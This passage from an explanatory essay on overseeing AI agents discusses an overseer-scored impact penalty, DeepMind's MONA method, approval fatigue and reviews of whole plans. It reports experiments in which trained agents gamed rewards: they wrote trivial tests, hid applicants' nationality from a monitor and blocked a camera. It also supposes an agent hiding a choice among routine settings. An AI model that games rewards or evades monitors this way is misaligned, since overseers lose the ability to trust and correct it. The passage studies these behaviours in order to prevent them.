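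In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP for language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious one such as doing nothing. The overseers score each proposal, and the penalty is the total difference between its scores and the cautious action's scores. The system then picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty.

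It also adjusts the weight of the penalty after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the observed loss, from 0 to 1, α is the loss rate the user will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a full loss raises λ by 0.95, and 19 safe actions bring it back down. Overman and Bayati prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run loss rate settles at or below α. In a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

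The method would help less with the network. Nobody observes a loss when a better plan disappears, so λ would not rise. The overseers score only what the agent proposes, so they would never score a network it had not thought of. Each penalty is also measured from that step's cautious action, with no running total, so a series of small deviations could pass one at a time.

### MONA and rewards from later steps

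An alternative to penalising an agent for lost options is to change what it gains by arranging the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. Some hacks need several steps, each of which may look harmless. The Google DeepMind researchers designed MONA to remove the incentive for such sequences even when the overseer cannot detect them.

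In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. If an odd first step makes a later reward easier to get, training strengthens the odd step. MONA uses only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps never reach the earlier choice. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

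Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same feedback for both.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code to pass them | Very simple tests and poor code that passed them | A lower measured score, but better code on separate tests |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide from the rewritten text | Nationality hidden in the wording, where a monitor missed it | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
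| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box used to block the camera, then both pushed in | One box pushed in |

In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, so an agent could raise its score by passing on the nationality without the monitor detecting it. The ordinarily trained agent described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English applicant with the same finances doubtfully. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

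MONA lost its advantage when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with the rewritten text. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. An overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step seems wise, and not reward it for its outcome.

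A MONA agent will normally earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, which is an improvement when the extra reward came from cheating. But the agent would also struggle to learn good strategies that people cannot understand beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 in Go, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In the box task, an agent with a less accurate overseer needed to plan further ahead to succeed, and planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought better monitoring would usually be enough.

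The evidence comes from small tasks built to show the problem. The two language tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. The researchers had told it to program badly so that training had room to improve it. The tasks show that the mechanism can work, but not how much ability a long project would lose.

In the hospital example, MONA would address one possible cause of a bad sequence. Ordinary training that rewarded finished projects could teach an agent to settle the format early, because managers rarely turn back once the records have moved. MONA would remove that incentive. But an overseer who has never heard of the network will still prefer the format that is ready six weeks sooner, so the agent will earn approval for choosing it and learn to choose it again. An overseer who knows about the network could rate that choice lower, but MONA does not give the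 overseer that knowledge.

### Too many questions

One objection to the five questions is that people already tire of approving actions, and many experienced users of coding agents turn on automatic approval. Asking all five questions about each of an agent's 400 actions would require 2,000 answers, and by the hundredth the manager would probably be answering without much thought.

Asking about four groups of actions would take 20 answers, and a manager could reduce that further by comparing whole plans once, at the start. The manager could then answer the foreclosure question only when a step commits money, moves data or makes a promise to someone outside the hospital. The manager or the software's developer should set that rule, because an agent that forms its own groups could hide the choice of format among routine settings. No one has tested whether people would answer even these few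 questions carefully.

### Rivals drafted by the same system

An agent that drafts the alternatives to its own plan may produce weak ones without intending to mislead. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of overlooking the network each time it drafts a plan. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all four overlook it is about 41 per cent. If the drafts fail together for the same reason, such as a prompt that asks for a package to buy, the chance stays at 80 per cent and the extra drafts only give the reader more to read.

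A different model could help if it works from the hospital's goal without first seeing the agent's plan. People outside the project may help more, since staff at the neighbouring hospitals already know about the network. An approver should also be wary of an alternative that loses on every measure. Serious alternatives usually have some advantage, so this one may have been included to make the preferred plan look good.

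### The price of comparing whole plans

Reviewing a whole plan takes time and can be less accurate than checking small steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately, and a five-year hospital plan may be too large. A manager could instead treat the choice between short drafts of the plan as one decision, check the few facts on which the drafts differ, and then review the chosen plan's actions in smaller groups. This two-stage approach is an inference from their advice, and it resembles tiering.

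The amount of checking can depend on the money at stake. If phoning the neighbouring hospitals and pricing three rivals takes $15,000 of staff time, and a better plan would save $400,000, the review pays for itself if it finds such a plan about once in 27 tries. The same review would be a waste for a $300 purchase that the hospital can return next week. A cheap action may still deserve the review if other work will soon depend on it, because what matters is the cost of reversing it later.
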